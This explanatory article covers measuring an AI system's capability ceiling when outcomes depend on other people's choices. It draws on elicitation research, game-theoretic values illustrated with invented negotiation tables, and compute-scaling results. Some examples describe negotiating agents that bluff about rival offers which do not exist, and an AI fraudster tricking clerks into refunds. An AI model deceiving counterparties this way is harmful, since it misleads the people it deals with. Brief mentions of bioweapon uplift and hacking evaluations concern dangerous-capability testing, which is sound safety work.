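# How to measure an AI system's capability ceiling when its achievable outcomes depend on others' choices

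## What is a capability ceiling, and why measure it?

A capability ceiling is the best result an AI system can achieve on a task, given stated elicitation and stated choices by others. Elicitation is everything an evaluator does to bring out the system's abilities, including the wording of the prompt, the tools, the computing budget and sometimes extra training. Others are the people and AI systems, besides the evaluator and the system being tested, whose choices affect the outcome. If the task is to prove a theorem, there may be no others, and the ceiling depends only on the system and the elicitation. If the task is to sell a car, break into a guarded network or change someone's mind, the result also depends on a buyer, a security team or a listener, so a test score reflects their choices as well as the system's abilities.

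### Models, agents and tests

A model is a computer program that turns inputs into outputs such as text or predictions. Most current models learn from data instead of following hand-written rules. A system is one or more models combined with other components, such as a chat window. An AI agent is a system that pursues goals with little or no human oversight, using tools and acting on its surroundings, for example by creating files or taking actions on the web. These definitions follow the glossary in *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues), a survey of the field with contributions from more than 100 experts.

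Language models read and write text in tokens, each a word or part of a word. Evaluators usually measure a model's computation in tokens and cap it with a token budget, the maximum number the model may read and write during one attempt. On its own, a language model only produces text. To act, it needs a scaffold, which is software that gives it tools and memory and runs it in a loop. The scaffold runs any command in the model's output, feeds back the result and prompts the model for the next step. Testing "an agent" therefore means testing a scaffold and a model together, as *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, an engineering guide from Claude's developer, Anthropic, states explicitly.

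The same guide defines terms for the test itself. A task is a single problem with defined inputs and a success criterion. Each attempt is a trial, and evaluators run several because outputs vary from run to run. A benchmark is a standardised set of tasks for comparing systems. The outcome of a trial is the state of the world at the end, whatever the agent reports. If a booking agent announces that it has booked a flight, the outcome is whether the airline's database holds a reservation. Claude Opus 4.5 once "failed" a flight-booking task because it found a loophole in the airline's policy that served the customer better than the expected answer did. A ceiling always depends on the success criterion, and a badly written criterion can hide an ability the system has.

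### Can do and tends to do

Evaluators distinguish a system's capabilities from its propensities. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (2026) informally describes capabilities as what a system can do and propensities as what it tends to do. For example, a model's ability to write working malware is a capability, while its tendency to refuse when a stranger asks for malware is a propensity.

The difference has a mathematical form, which Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, set out. For a capability they use a standard model from educational testing:

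P(success) = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's ability, b is the difficulty of the item, a is how sharply success rises around that difficulty, and σ is the S-shaped logistic function, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half. More ability always helps. A propensity behaves differently, because a system can have too much of it or too little, so the model multiplies two such curves:

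P(success) ∝ σ(a(θ − b_lower)) × σ(a(b_upper − θ))

Now θ measures the strength of the tendency, and success is likely only when θ is between the two limits. Their example is a choice between $10 for certain, a 50% chance of $30 and a 1% chance of $500. The options pay $10, $15 and $5 on average, so an agent trying to earn the most should choose the second. A reckless agent might calculate these averages correctly and still choose the 1% chance of $500, just as an overcautious one might still choose the certain $10.

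Romero-Alvarado and colleagues pushed six families of language models towards one tendency or its opposite, and found that capabilities and propensities together predicted success better than either alone. A raw test score therefore mixes the two. That is fine for many purposes, but an evaluator looking for a ceiling wants to remove the effect of propensity, because a refusal and an inability both score zero. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2025) reports a philosophical account that suits this aim, in which a system has a capability to do X just when it would reliably succeed at X if it "tried". On that account, a failed trial is rather weak evidence of inability unless the evaluator has reason to think the system was trying.

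Propensities still matter for judging risk because they affect how likely a system is to use its capabilities. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities (2026)* therefore recommends assessing them alongside dangerous capabilities. A ceiling sets a limit on possible outcomes but is a poor forecast of typical ones.

### Who needs a ceiling

For a company that wants an AI system to process its invoices, an average score from the company's own setup is a reasonable measure of how well the system usually does there. Developers, regulators and defenders often have a question that such an average can't answer.

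A developer deciding whether to release a model may write a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that a system is acceptably safe in a given setting. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives an example of a claim such a case can make, that the system cannot cause serious harm however anyone modifies or uses it. This is a claim about a maximum, so a thousand failures under one setup cannot establish it, because a single reliable success under another would refute it. Developers have run into this difficulty. Bengio and colleagues recount that several companies released models in 2025 with additional safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

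Regulators and companies face much the same problem when they apply their capability thresholds (levels of ability that trigger extra precautions). A system that scores below a threshold with a plain prompt may cross it with better tools. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's commitment to use prompt engineering, fine-tuning (further training on additional data) and tools to "avoid underestimating model capabilities". The assessment gave that commitment only half marks because the developer had not tied its effort to the effort a malicious user might make.

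Defenders preparing for misuse need that link most of all. The UK AI Security Institute's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments* points out that malicious users differ in technical skill, subject knowledge and the computing power they can afford. The institute, a government body that tests advanced models, uses elicitation experiments partly to work out what each type of actor could get from a model. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) observes that results at large token budgets indicate what well-resourced actors could achieve, while results at small budgets show what everyone else could. A hospital worried about petty criminals and an army worried about a rival state may need different ceilings for the same model.

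An average score under one setup can understate a system's ceiling because the setup may be a poor one. McFadyen and colleagues compare testing a system with one modest budget and a single chance to answer to examining a human expert under severe time pressure. According to the AI Security Institute, research indicates that elicitation can improve performance about as much as a five- to twentyfold increase in training compute. Averaging over tasks also hides differences that would matter to a defender. A score of 40% could mean that a system solves each task 40% of the time, or that it always solves 40% of the tasks and never solves the rest.

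Most of these errors are underestimates. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* notes that assessments tend to underestimate worst-case risk, because the worst behaviour testers find is only a lower bound on the worst that a model could do. That reasoning is sound when the shortfall comes from weak elicitation, but it can fail when the result also depends on other people's choices. A test against an undefended network, or against a simulated customer who believes everything, can produce a higher score than the system would ever reach outside the laboratory. A single test can therefore understate a system's capability because elicitation is weak and overstate it because the simulated people or defences offer too little resistance.

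### Writing it down: S(m, e, r)

To keep the two sources of error apart, let S(m, e, r) be the success rate of system m under elicitation e when others choose r. An evaluator estimates S by fixing all three inputs, running many trials and calculating the share that succeed. If a task yields a score, such as a price, S can be the average score instead.

The letter m stands for whatever stays fixed when the evaluator changes the test, which in practice is a named version of a model. Carro and colleagues draw a similar line between a system's identity and its operational context, which includes the tools, the settings and the token limit. The context belongs in e, and so does the scaffold, even though a finished product ships with one. Fine-tuning is harder to classify because it alters the model itself. It goes in e here because an outsider with enough access could fine-tune the released model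 too.

The letter r can stand for a single act, but more often it stands for a way of responding. For example, a seller's r might be "accept anything above $70, otherwise lower the price by $5 each round, and walk away if insulted".

The evaluator controls e and can try to maximise over it by testing different combinations of prompt, scaffold and budget and keeping the best. No search covers every possibility, so the result is an estimate from below. The evaluator does not control r, the behaviour of the others, outside the test. Inside a test, the evaluator has to supply some version of them, and evaluations of conversational agents often use a second language model to play the customer, as Anthropic describes. But that choice does not determine how real customers will behave. The evaluator therefore has to choose a rule for handling r, and assuming the most helpful others, the most hostile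 or some average mix will generally give different ceilings for the same model.

### An agent buys a bicycle

Suppose someone sends an AI agent to buy a used bicycle and counts it as a success if the agent buys one for $60 or less. Walmart already uses automated systems to negotiate contracts with thousands of smaller suppliers, according to *Strategic Bargaining in Multi-Buyer Markets* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2026), and *The Automated but Risky Game* (2025) describes experiments in which one AI agent haggles with another over real consumer products. In such a deal, the seller has a lowest acceptable price, the buyer has a budget, and neither can see the other's figure.

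Changing the agent's instructions, tools or training changes e. *MERIT Feedback Elicits Better Bargaining in LLM Negotiators* (Oh, Aghazada and colleagues, 2026) scored buyer agents on price and on whether they got the goods they wanted, then fed the scores back through prompts and fine-tuning. As a result, several models closed more deals. The experiment illustrates the mechanism, but it is weak evidence of how much current agents would gain, because it used models from the long-outdated GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 generation.

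Changing the seller changes r. In the same study, a Gemini 1.5 Pro buyer paid an average of $444.60 for a camera when the seller opened at $550, and $432.10 when the seller opened at $520. When the buyer made the first offer, the average fell to $422.60. An evaluator also has to state who moves first, because that is a rule of the task.

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) tested this with real goods. For a week in the company's San Francisco office, AI agents traded the belongings of 69 employees without human intervention. In some runs of the market, everyone was represented by Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's strongest model. In others, each person had a 50% chance of getting the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5 instead. Deals between an Opus seller and a Haiku buyer averaged $24.18, while deals between two Opus agents averaged $18.63. The selling model was the same, but the average price differed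 with the buyer's model. Part of that gap may reflect different goods. Comparing sales of the same item gives a smaller but more trustworthy difference. An Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer, when the mean price in the market was about $20.

Changing e had much less effect there. Some employees told their agents to bargain aggressively, but once Anthropic accounted for the higher asking prices these people had set, the instruction had no statistically significant effect on what they earned. Elicitation may still matter in bargaining, because a participant's remark about tone in an interview of under ten minutes is far less thorough than an evaluator's search for the best setup.

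The two influences also interact, which invented numbers show most easily. Let the bicycle agent have these success rates, with the same model throughout:

| Elicitation (e) | Trusting seller | Suspicious seller |
|---|---|---|
| Plain prompt | 50% | 20% |
| Scaffold that bluffs about rival offers | 80% | 10% |
| Scaffold that looks up past sale prices | 70% | 45% |

An evaluator who tunes the agent against trusting sellers will settle on the bluffing scaffold and report 80%. Against suspicious sellers, that scaffold scores 10%, although the same model could have reached 45% with the other scaffold. More tuning against trusting sellers would not have recovered the missing 35 points, even though they look like an ordinary elicitation failure, because the evaluator was searching for the best e against the wrong r. Someone has to decide which sellers count before the search for the best elicitation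 can start.

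## What counts as the most a system can achieve when others also choose?

Knowing what people mean when they say that a model *can* do something helps us decide which sellers, listeners or defenders a test should assume. The account mentioned earlier, which ties capability to reliable success when the system "tries", comes from *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?* (Harding and Sharadin, 2024), which adapted it from the philosophy of human abilities. The full version, called a conditional analysis, requires only that the model reliably succeed when it tries under some set of background conditions, such as the wording of the prompt and the method for picking each token of the output. This definition works well for a model that adds numbers, but when the task involves other people, whether the model counts as capable depends heavily on how we interpret "some" and "reliably".

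### When a model counts as trying

In this sense, a model tries to do X when aiming at X is the best explanation of its output, whether or not it wants anything. Harding and Sharadin propose a behavioural test for this. The output should change when the evaluator alters something that matters to X, and stay the same when the evaluator alters something that doesn't. A model that is adding will change its answer to 23 + 34 if 23 becomes 24, but not if the question becomes "what is the sum of 23 and 34?" A model told to output 57 whatever the question will answer 23 + 34 correctly but give the same answer to 24 + 34, which shows that it was following the instruction rather than adding. Similarly, evaluators can detect that a model has memorised a benchmark's answers by giving it new questions.

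The same test would work for an agent that negotiates with suppliers. Its next message should change if the supplier's offer rises from a 5% discount to 8%, but not if the supplier signs with a different name. But it can be hard to say in advance which changes are irrelevant, and Harding and Sharadin concede that for some tasks almost any change to the input matters. They also accept that behaviour alone may not be enough to determine what a model is aiming at, in which case researchers would have to examine its internal workings.

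To measure a capability, the evaluator runs the model under several sets of background conditions, discards every output that fails the test for trying, and checks whether the model reliably succeeds on the rest under at least one set. If an agent makes a real attempt in 40 of 100 trials and succeeds in 36 of those, it scores 90%, whereas counting all the trials would give 36%. Harding and Sharadin warn against trusting such a score when the model tries on only a narrow range of cases. This is a serious concern in negotiations, where an agent may give up immediately with hostile suppliers and persist with friendly ones. Discarding the trials in which it gave up then removes most of the hostile suppliers, so the 90% mainly reflects how the agent performs with friendly ones. Counting attempts separately for each kind of supplier would at least expose the problem.

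Trying can also get in the way of succeeding. A standard counterexample is a person who can dance, but not by trying to, because trying makes her nervous and she flails about. *Dispositional accounts of abilities* (Vetter and Jaster 2017) shows that some of the old problems with the conditional analysis also affect a newer theory, on which an ability is a disposition to succeed when trying. Harding and Sharadin mention a repair, which is to ask whether the agent would succeed if it tried some other action within reach. For example, an agent that tries directly for a discount may annoy the supplier, but it may get the discount if it tries instead to have a pleasant conversation about unsold stock. An evaluator therefore has to search over everything the system could do, including plans that don't look like attempts at the task.

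### Other people among the conditions

Harding and Sharadin explain why reliability matters with an imaginary model called UNIFORM, which picks every token at random. With enough luck it could produce any text, including a brilliant sales pitch, yet almost no claim about its abilities would be true. A capable model has to succeed across a range of queries, meaning the individual cases of the task, but it only needs one favourable set of background conditions. That is sensible for prompts, because a model that adds correctly with one prompt can add, even if it adds badly with another.

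Letting an evaluator choose the background conditions makes much less sense when those conditions include other people. The evaluator could pick a supplier who agrees to everything, watch the agent succeed every time, and conclude that it can negotiate. Even a terrible negotiator would pass this test, as long as it actually negotiated.

The evaluator could instead include the other people in the queries, so that the agent has to succeed across a range of suppliers. The evaluator would then have to decide whether "reliably" means succeeding with most of the suppliers the agent is likely to meet or with every kind of supplier there is. Harding and Sharadin don't set a single threshold. They note that for a harmful capability, such as producing hate speech, even one situation that brings it out may be a concern.

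Part of the disagreement comes from an ambiguity in "can" that philosophers have long discussed. "Jian can hit a home run" describes a general ability. "Jian can hit a home run on the next pitch" describes a specific one, which he may lack because of what the pitcher is about to throw, even if he is an excellent hitter. Harding and Sharadin apply the distinction to a model behind a perfect content filter, which blocks every harmful output before the user sees it. The model keeps its general ability to produce such outputs but lacks the specific one in that deployment, much as a person remains able to break vases when the one in front of them is thickly padded.

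For claims about a particular deployment, one approach is to draw the queries from what the model will meet there and vary only the conditions that can vary in practice. Extending this approach to other people means choosing a response set, the set of choices by others that an evaluation treats as possible. A specific ability then comes with a stated response set. How to combine the results from different responses into one number remains an open question.

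### Four ways to combine the responses

Suppose the evaluator has chosen the best elicitation available, and let A be the set of plans that the system can follow under it. A plan specifies everything the system will do, including what it does after each possible reply. Let R be the response set, and let u(a, r) be the success rate when the system follows plan a and others choose r. The evaluator can use u to compare plans, whereas S(m, e, r) from the previous section is the success rate for whichever plan the system happens to follow.

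| Value | Formula | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Best-case | max over a, max over r, of u(a, r) | Others choose whatever suits the system best |
| Population | max over a of Σ w(r) u(a, r) | Others choose r with frequency w(r) |
| Second-mover | min over r, max over a, of u(a, r) | The system sees r before choosing a |
| Guaranteed | max over a, min over r, of u(a, r) | One plan has to cope with every r |

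An invented example makes the formulas easier to follow. An AI agent negotiates with suppliers on behalf of a café, and it succeeds if the supplier agrees to at least 10% off. Its bold plan asks for 15% and hints at a rival offer that doesn't exist. Its balanced plan asks for 10% and offers a longer contract in return. Its guarded plan opens at 5%, with documents to support every claim, and asks for more only if the supplier wants to discuss them. The success rates are as follows:

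| Plan | Cooperative supplier | Indifferent supplier | Suspicious supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.0 |
| Balanced | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.3 |
| Guarded | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.5 |

The guarded plan does badly with cooperative suppliers because they tend to accept 5% on the spot, which ends the talks short of the target.

The best-case value is the largest number in the table, 0.9. Now suppose 50% of suppliers are cooperative, 30% indifferent and 20% suspicious. The bold plan then averages 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.0 = 0.60, the balanced plan 0.51 and the guarded plan 0.32. The population value is the highest of these averages, 0.60.

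To find the second-mover value, we take the best entry in each column (0.9, 0.5 and 0.5) and choose the smallest, which is 0.5. To find the guaranteed value, we take the worst entry in each row (0.0, 0.3 and 0.2) and choose the largest, which is 0.3 and comes from the balanced plan.

The agent can raise its guaranteed value from 0.3 to 0.4 by randomising. Suppose it flips a coin before each negotiation and follows the balanced plan on heads and the guarded plan on tails. It then succeeds 40% of the time with cooperative suppliers (halfway between 0.6 and 0.2), 45% with indifferent ones and 40% with suspicious ones. This works only if suppliers don't know how the coin landed. A shrewd supplier who knew the guarded plan was coming would accept 5% at once, and one who knew the balanced plan was coming would be suspicious. The agent would then average only 0.25, which is worse than the 0.3 it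 can guarantee by following the balanced plan every time.

So the same agent, with the same elicitation, has a ceiling of 0.9, 0.60, 0.5, 0.4 or 0.3. The formulas also show that weak elicitation and badly chosen others cause different errors. Better elicitation adds plans to A or improves existing ones, which can never lower any of the four values. Adding responses to R can raise the best-case value, but it may lower the second-mover and guaranteed values and cannot raise them.

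### One plan for everyone, or a plan for each

The second-mover and guaranteed values differ only in the order of "max" and "min". Suppose the café wants a success rate of at least 0.5. The bold plan achieves this with cooperative and indifferent suppliers, and the guarded plan achieves it with suspicious ones, but no single plan achieves it with every kind of supplier. In logical notation, ∀r ∃a (for every response, some plan succeeds) is true here, but ∃a ∀r (some single plan succeeds for every response) is false. The second statement always implies the first, so the guaranteed value can never exceed the second-mover value.

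*Effectivity functions, game forms, games, and rights* (Peleg, 1998) contains a small example of how the order of choices affects what a person can guarantee. Two people each own a white shirt and a blue shirt. If they dress at the same time, neither can make sure that the colours match. If one of them sees the other's shirt first, she can make sure of it by copying. Her guaranteed success rate is 0.5 when they dress at the same time, because flipping a coin gives her an even chance of matching whatever the other wears. It rises to 1 when she dresses second, although her skill hasn't changed.

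The information available to the system is therefore part of the task, and an evaluator has to specify it. Suppose the café's agent could ask a few harmless questions and work out from the answers which kind of supplier it was dealing with. "Ask first, then choose" would count as another plan, with success rates of 0.9, 0.5 and 0.5. It would raise the guaranteed value to 0.5 and the population value to 0.70. If the questions made suppliers wary, the gain would be smaller.

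Aumann (1961) defined game theory's terms for the two orders in *The Core of a Cooperative Game Without Side Payments*. A group of players is α-effective for a result if it has one joint strategy that secures the result whatever everyone else does. It is β-effective if, for each strategy of everyone else, it has some strategy, possibly a different one each time, that secures the result. Aumann let all players randomise, so a β-effective group can adapt its strategy to the probabilities with which the others choose their actions, but it doesn't see which actions the randomisation selects.

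With that restriction, the two ideas coincide for two players. John von Neumann's minimax theorem says that when both sides may randomise over finitely many choices and one side's gain is the other's loss, the order of "max" and "min" makes no difference to the average result. The theorem applies to the café example if the suppliers count as one opponent. If they are cooperative a third of the time and suspicious two thirds of the time, the bold plan averages 0.3 and the other two average 0.4 each. Even knowing these odds, the agent can't average more than 0.4, which the coin flip already guaranteed. The rise to a second-mover value of 0.5 comes entirely from seeing which supplier has actually turned up.

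Aumann also showed that the two ideas can give different answers when success has more than one part. Two partners jointly choose top or bottom while an outsider chooses left or right. Top and left gives the first partner 1 and the second −1, bottom and right gives them −1 and 1, and the other two combinations give both of them 0. The partners want neither of them to average below 0. If they know that the outsider chooses left with probability q, they can ensure this by choosing top with probability 1 − q, because the gains and losses then cancel. They can't ensure it without knowing q, because any chance of top gives the second partner a negative average if the outsider always chooses left, and any chance of bottom does the same to the first if the outsider always chooses right. An evaluator could face the same difficulty with an agent that has to win a discount and keep the supplier's goodwill.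 The agent may be able to guarantee a certain level of each goal separately without having any single plan that guarantees both levels together.

Aumann suspected that β-effectiveness might turn out to be the more important idea, because it fits games that people play repeatedly. If others have one way of playing that keeps a group below its target, they can repeat it and hold the group there in the long run. The outcomes a group can keep getting are those that nobody can block this way. That standard is reasonable for an agent that deals with the same suppliers every week and can learn their habits, but α-effectiveness is safer for a single deal with a stranger.

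Later work turned these notions into general tools. Moulin and Peleg (1982), in *Cores of effectivity functions and implementation theory*, studied committees and recorded which sets of outcomes each group of voters can force. Pauly (2002), in *A Modal Logic for Coalitional Power in Games*, formalised the same idea as Coalition Logic, in which [C]φ means that group C can guarantee that φ is true. The group must choose one joint strategy that works against every reply, so this is α-effectiveness. The guaranteed value is the highest success rate for which the system, as a group of one, is α-effective. Such logics usually classify a group only as effective or not, but *Modal Extensions of Łukasiewicz Logic for Modeling Coalitional Power* (2014) generalises α-effectiveness to a scale with several degrees.

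Coalition Logic covers a single round of choices, while *Alternating-Time Temporal Logic* (Alur, Henzinger and Kupferman, 2002) covers long sequences of them. The two logics appeared independently, according to *The temporal logic of coalitional goal assignments in concurrent multi-player games* (2020). Alur and colleagues were interested in computer systems whose behaviour depends partly on their surroundings. Engineers of these systems need to know not only whether something happens in every possible run or in at least one, but also whether a component can bring it about no matter how everything around it behaves.

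Their example is a computer in which several processors share a memory, and engineers want to be sure that no processor is ever permanently locked out. An earlier check of one such design used a formula that tested only whether a processor can always get access eventually *if all the processors cooperate*. Alur and colleagues call this "collaborative possibility", and contrast it with "adversarial possibility", in which the processor gets access whatever the others do. A design can pass the first check and still let one processor lock another out permanently. Collaborative possibility corresponds in logic to the best-case value, and adversarial possibility to the guaranteed value.

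Alur and colleagues point out a practical advantage of the adversarial version. If a component can guarantee a result by itself, it can still do so as part of a larger system, whereas a merely possible result may become impossible there. By the same reasoning, a guaranteed value should carry over to new surroundings if the others there choose from the same response set, while a best-case value may not.

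A guaranteed value can still be hard to find. When every player can see the whole state of the game, the time a computer needs to check whether particular players can force an outcome is proportional to the size of the game, but that size tends to grow exponentially with the length of the system's description. When players see only part of the state, the problem is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can solve every case. Buyers and sellers hide their limits from each other, so evaluators of negotiating agents will usually have to estimate the guaranteed value.

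### What others hand to the system

The best-case value wrongly credits a system for other people's generosity. If the response set includes a supplier who grants a discount to anyone who writes in, every system that can send an email has a best-case value of 1. UNIFORM would also score 1 if the supplier accepted gibberish. *Abilities* (Maier and Kikkert, 2025), an entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, treats abilities and affordances (roughly, the possibilities for action that surroundings offer) as different kinds of power. A gullible supplier is an affordance, and the best-case value combines the system's ability with the best affordance in the response set into one number.

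A natural correction is to subtract what a trivial agent achieves against the same responses. For the café, let the trivial agent send every supplier one fixed message asking for 10% off, and suppose that it succeeds with 70% of cooperative suppliers, 20% of indifferent ones and no suspicious ones. These numbers are invented as well. Subtracting them from each row gives the margin that each plan adds:

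| Plan | Cooperative supplier | Indifferent supplier | Suspicious supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bold | +0.2 | +0.3 | 0.0 |
| Balanced | −0.1 | +0.3 | +0.3 |
| Guarded | −0.5 | +0.2 | +0.5 |

The score of 0.9 shrinks to a margin of 0.2 over the trivial agent's fixed message. The largest margin is now 0.5, for the guarded plan with suspicious suppliers, where the fixed message scores 0. With cooperative suppliers, two of the three plans do worse than the fixed message. The population value of 0.60 is 0.19 above the trivial agent's average of 0.41 across the same mix. The guaranteed value stays at 0.4 because the trivial agent's guaranteed value is 0.

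The subtraction depends heavily on the choice of trivial agent. UNIFORM would be a poor choice here because it fails with every ordinary supplier, so subtracting its score of zero changes nothing. A fixed template, or whatever the user would otherwise have sent, is probably more informative. Responses that nearly any agent could exploit are also less informative. If the trivial agent already succeeds 95% of the time, even a perfect negotiator can add only 0.05.

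A margin measures only what the system adds to the success rate, and some people need to know the total. If a one-line email already persuades 70% of a company's clerks to issue a refund, an AI fraudster that succeeds 90% of the time adds only 20 points, but the company still loses the money in 90% of cases. It seems best to report both the margin and the raw rate, because the margin helps in deciding whether the AI system has made matters worse, and the raw rate helps in deciding how much to spend on training the clerks.

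### When others can simply refuse

The guaranteed value has the opposite defect. If the table had a fourth supplier who never gives discounts, every plan would score 0.0 in that column, so the guaranteed value would drop from 0.4 to 0 and the second-mover value from 0.5 to 0. The same happens wherever someone can refuse for no reason, hang up or walk away. The zero is accurate in that no negotiator can force a sale, but it is useless for comparing systems because the best negotiator in the world and UNIFORM would both get it.

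The usual reply is to restrict the response set to choices that people might plausibly make. *A Logical Framework for Coalitional Effectivity in Dynamic Procedures* (Pauly, 2001) gives good support for this. It observes that effectivity describes what groups can achieve regardless of what they want, and that predicting what they will do also requires knowing their preferences. A supplier with a warehouse full of ageing coffee loses money by refusing every buyer, so an evaluator has a reason to leave that response out, though records of how real suppliers behave would be a better reason.

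Restricting the response set also carries risks, because whoever chooses the set can change the ceiling without changing the system. Leaving out the suspicious suppliers would raise the guaranteed value from 0.4 to 0.5, and an evaluator who had already seen the results might be tempted to call suspicion implausible. Fixing the set before the test removes that temptation. The right set also depends on who will use the result. A company that plans to protect itself by refusing all discount requests should include refusal in the set, because it wants to know whether refusing works. A company that needs to keep making deals can't rely on that defence and should exclude it.

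The population value is much less sensitive to refusal. If 1% of suppliers refuse everyone and the rest keep their proportions, it falls only from 0.60 to 0.594. However, it holds only while the mix of suppliers stays the same. Suppliers who discover that the rival offers were invented will become suspicious and may warn others. If the mix shifts from 50/30/20 to 20/30/50, the bold plan falls from 0.60 to 0.33, and the balanced plan becomes the best choice at 0.42. A population value should therefore be reported with a date as well as a mix, and it is least reliable where people have a strong reason to adapt. Researchers who study games partly address this by measuring exploitability, which is how much opponents can gain by switching to a best response.

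The second-mover value is appropriate when others commit themselves first. For example, a shop commits itself by publishing its refund policy, which an agent can read before deciding what to write. When others can instead watch the agent and then respond, the order of moves is reversed and the second-mover value is too high. Like the guaranteed value, it is also sensitive to a single hopeless column, so it needs an equally carefully chosen response set.

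### Does the capability belong to the system alone?

Someone might object that all of this confuses what a system can do with what happens to it. On this view, capability belongs to the system, and other people are part of the environment, like the weather. The view has considerable merit. Harding and Sharadin describe a man called Kevin who can tell Ming vases from forgeries. He may fail in a dark room, but he still has the ability, because it depends on what is in his head. Similarly, a good negotiator doesn't become a bad one when dealing with a stubborn supplier.

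There is also a practical argument for treating capability as a property of the model itself: developers and regulators need something stable to compare between models and to write into rules. The developer ships one fixed model to everyone. If its capability depended on other people, it would differ between two cities on the same day and change whenever the public became warier, even though nobody had altered the model. Harding and Sharadin's account of the content filter shows that capability can be described this way without contradiction, since the model keeps its general ability while the deployment blocks it.

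Much of this is compatible with the four values. The whole table of success rates, with a row for each plan and a column for each response, can be treated as a description of the system. If the mix of suppliers changes, for example because suspicious ones become more common, the weights w(r) change but the table stays the same. Someone who holds that capability belongs to the system alone can say that the table is the capability and that the four values are different ways of using it.

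With that concession, however, the view no longer gives each system a single number. If one system's table has better results in the first column and another's has better results in the last, we can't say which system is the more capable negotiator until someone specifies which suppliers matter. Evaluators can usually agree on standard lighting, because hardly anyone cares how well Kevin judges vases in the dark. A standard supplier is harder to choose, because good and bad negotiators get similar results with a supplier who is very helpful or very stubborn.

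Unlike the weather, other people also respond to the system. The lighting in Kevin's room doesn't get worse when he learns to spot forgeries, but forgers may well change their methods, and suppliers who have met the bold plan may stop believing in rival offers. The columns that matter can therefore depend on which plan the system follows, so other people's behavior can't be treated as fixed in the four values. A claim that a model can negotiate can be about the model alone, but a claim that it can win a discount 60% of the time has to specify from whom.

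## How much do compute, repeated attempts and scaffolds change the result?

If the same model scores higher under a different setup on a task that involves no one else, such as a maths test, the difference comes from elicitation or luck. Such tasks show how much elicitation matters before other people's choices complicate the result. In the broadest experiment of this kind, McFadyen and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) gave models far more computation than benchmarks usually allow, let them revise their answers, and tracked how scores rose as the models used more tokens.

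### Larger token budgets

The main experiment tested six models, three successive releases each from Anthropic and OpenAI, ending with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 in early 2026. It used five benchmarks: TerminalBench (command-line tasks), SWE-Bench Pro (changes to real software), FrontierMath (expert-level mathematics), HealthBench (medical conversations graded against doctors' criteria) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions from many subjects). Earlier results from two of AISI's cybersecurity tests brought the totals to seven benchmarks and 12 models. All 12 models are now at least half a year old, and developers have since released stronger ones.

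Every model in the main experiment got the same three aids. The first was a budget of 5 to 30 million tokens per run (one attempt from a fresh start). The second was compaction, which kept the run within the model's context window, the limited amount of text it can take in at once. Whenever the record of a run passed 130,000 tokens, the model summarised the earlier part and continued from the summary. The third was resubmission. After submitting an answer, the model received a prompt to refine it or try something different, up to 999 times. A second language model ended the run if three or more answers in a row were essentially the same.

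Each model attempted each task ten times. In five attempts, it received only confirmation that its answer had been saved. In the other five, it received feedback on whether the answer was right or, on HealthBench, how many points the answer had earned.

The table shows how much the average score rose between the largest budget that published tests typically use and the budget in this experiment. The last column gives the average gain per tenfold increase in tokens, roughly calculated from the other three columns.

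| Benchmark | Typical budget (tokens) | Budget here (tokens) | Gain (points) | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TerminalBench | 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 | 9.2 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 | 1.0 |
| FrontierMath | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 | 11.7 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 | 6.3 |
| HealthBench | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 | 0.1 |

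TerminalBench's raw gain was small, but its token budget grew by only about a third. Relative to the size of the increase, the extra tokens helped almost as much there as on FrontierMath. HealthBench is the exception, since a budget 625 times larger barely changed its score. On SWE-Bench Pro, most of the benefit seems to come before 16 million tokens. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, a summary of this and related work, reports a gain of about 25% on the two software benchmarks when the budget rises from 1 million to 10 million tokens.

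McFadyen and colleagues suggest that extra tokens help most when a model can use them to search, check and revise. A model can run its code to see whether it crashes, but it has no comparable way to test medical advice. They also allow for more mundane explanations of the flat HealthBench result, such as an unsuitable scaffold or a grader that can't recognise better answers.

The gains differ widely between models. The reported spread is 11.0 points on FrontierMath and 10.4 on Humanity's Last Exam, nearly as large as the average gains. The FrontierMath result is less reliable because the experiment used only 12 of its problems, and the newer models may have seen some of them in training.

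### Has the curve flattened?

If a model's score is still rising when the tokens run out, the score is only a lower bound on what the model can achieve. McFadyen and colleagues therefore measured how fast each score was rising at the cap, the largest budget they allowed:

g = (y(cap) − y(cap/2)) / log₁₀ 2

Here y(cap) is the score at the full budget, y(cap/2) is the score at half of it, and g is the growth in percentage points per tenfold increase in tokens. A curve counted as flat if g was below 1. Since log₁₀ 2 is about 0.3, this means the final doubling of tokens added less than about 0.3 points.

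On TerminalBench, all six models were still improving at 10 million tokens. All ten models that attempted AISI's short hacking challenges were still improving at the cap of 50 million. On HealthBench, all six had levelled off within the usual 16,000 tokens. Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. For example, five of the six models levelled off on Humanity's Last Exam between 64,000 and 5 million tokens when they received no feedback.

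A flat curve can mean different things. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, the oldest and newest of five models both levelled off, but the oldest had got stuck early and the newest had completed most of the steps. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) reports no plateau up to 100 million tokens in earlier tests on that network and a second one.

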